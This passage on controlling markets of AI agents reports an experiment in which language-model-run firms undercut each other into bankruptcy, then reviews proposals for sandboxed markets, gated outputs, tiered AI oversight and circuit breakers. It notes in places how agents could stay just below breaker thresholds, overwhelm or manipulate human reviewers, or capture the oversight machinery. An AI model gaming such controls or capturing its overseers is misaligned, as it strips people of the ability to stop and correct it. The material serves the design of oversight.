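Requiring two keys reduces the risk of each failure well below the 10% risk with a single keyholder. However, this assumes that the three keyholders act independently. If they work for the same foundation and follow the same person, the risk of misuse returns to about 10%, however many keys there are.

Bittensor's three keys authorise any change to the software, so whoever can use them to stop something can also use them to rewrite the payment rule. A principal could separate these powers by letting any one keyholder pause the system for a day, since a wrongful pause does limited damage, while requiring all three to change the rules. The principal would then need to trust each keyholder less, though repeated pauses could still ruin a competitor.

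### A crash without a conspiracy

A principal may need to stop a market even if nobody in it has broken a rule. In a second simulation from *Agent Bazaar*, the source of the Lemon Market experiment, Karten and colleagues had five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm ran on a language model, started with 500 in cash, and paid 1 per unit plus 2 a day in overheads. Every customer compared three randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. The firms had no instructions to collude or deceive anyone.

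| Model running the firms | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

The firms run by Gemini undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most went bankrupt, and the survivor, now a monopoly, raised its price to more than three times its cost. In the same market, the firms run by Sonnet settled on a price that kept them all in business. So if a principal's suppliers switched models without telling it, a stable market could collapse even though the principal hadn't changed its rules.

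Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. When customers saw only one price, giving three of the five firms this instruction reduced the bankruptcy rate to between 0.13 and 0.20 for all three models. When customers compared three prices, the rate was still above 0.80 in the Gemini and GPT markets with three instructed firms. When customers compared all five prices, the rate stayed above 0.65 for every model, even if all five firms had the instruction. Better-informed customers made undercutting more rewarding and the crash worse in this experiment, although they normally make a market work better.

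Training worked better than instructions. After Karten and colleagues trained a small model to stabilise the market, 68% of the ordinary firms competing alongside it survived, whereas none had survived before the training.

These rates come from three runs per setting, so 0.87 means 13 firms out of 15. The simulation also taxes 5% of each firm's cash every day, which makes it hard to build a reserve, so real firms may be sturdier. Under the remedy, five firms all refuse to lower their prices, and a regulator who sees only the prices may not be able to distinguish them from a cartel.

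### Designs for a market that someone can steer

Two Google DeepMind papers from 2025, *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*, offer the most detailed proposals for controlling such markets. Neither tests its proposals, and *Distributional AGI Safety* says that many of its measures still need developing.

#### Separate markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a "sandbox", a market with limited connections to the ordinary economy. They worry about something like the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading made share prices suddenly collapse. A separate currency for agents could help contain such a crash, because somebody would control the exchange of that currency for ordinary money.

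A completely sealed market would be useless, since its work would never reach a customer. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest gates, where agents would get outside data only through approved channels and people would check code, payments and messages before these affected the real world. This is probably the most useful idea for a principal with untrusted components, because the principal can block a component's output even without being able to stop the machine it runs on.

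According to the paper, every opening is a possible leak, and a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check what passes through. If a composite produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes five minutes to check, the principal needs more than 100 full-time reviewers. The principal would have to reserve human checks for the riskiest outputs and trust software with the rest.

Separation is also hard to maintain. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that no single actor controls how separate a market is, because anyone can build another connection. By default, a market will have many connections that nobody planned.

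#### Identity and oversight

Both papers propose tying agents to identifiable owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds credentials, such as a record of completed sales, that a marketplace would sign and a regulator could revoke. It also suggests proof of personhood, such as an iris scan, to show that an account belongs to a unique human. This would stop one person from claiming many people's share of a benefit, but not from running a bad component.

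Because agents trade too fast for people to follow, the paper proposes three tiers of oversight:

1. AI overseers watch the market, enforce simple rules and flag anything unusual.
2. Automated adjudicators freeze suspicious accounts or transactions and collect the evidence.
3. Human experts decide the new, complicated or high-stakes cases.

This is a sensible use of scarce human attention, but people see only what the first two tiers pass on. *Distributional AGI Safety* would also have AI judges decide whether a component has earned its pay or should lose its stake. It notes that the judges need protection from manipulation and should come from independent bodies. Because the judges are also evaluators, the principal again has to find someone to check their work honestly.

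#### Circuit breakers and charges

The paper's circuit breakers would respond in stages. If agents suddenly traded much faster, or one group began to monopolise resources, the market would first raise their transaction costs or limit their activity. In serious cases, it would pause all nonessential activity until overseers had worked out what was wrong.

Agents may learn to stay just below a circuit breaker's fixed threshold. Undercutting can also do damage too gradually to trigger one. If a breaker pauses trading when prices fall 20% in a day, sellers who start at 1.50 and cut their prices by 5% a day will be selling below a unit cost of 1 after eight days without triggering it.

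The paper suggests keeping the triggers hidden and changing them, as auditors do. Hidden, changing triggers are harder to game, but honest owners can't plan around rules they don't know. Numerai's experience with True Contribution suggests that participants dislike even being paid by a formula they can't calculate. Hidden rules also require more trust in whoever sets them, since outsiders can't easily tell a justified pause from a punitive one.

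Charges are a gentler way to steer agents. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so the market could charge more for entries that resemble existing ones, such as text that is 95% redundant in the paper's example. The market could also put a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage spam. But safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The paper suggests that buyers may pay extra for certified agents, but acknowledges that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

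#### Who guards the controls

All these measures need some central machinery, such as a registry of owners and a group with the authority to pause trading. *Distributional AGI Safety* recognises that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture this machinery and disable it or use it as a weapon. It calls for accountable and incorruptible governors but doesn't explain how to get them. Several independent oversight bodies would help, because capturing one of them wouldn't be enough to take control.

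*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with supervised pilots on limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles. A pilot could measure how long it takes to stop the system completely, how much delegated work continues afterwards, and whether the overseers notice a slow crash. It would be a weaker test of whether the system resists capture, because few people will try hard to capture a campus energy market.
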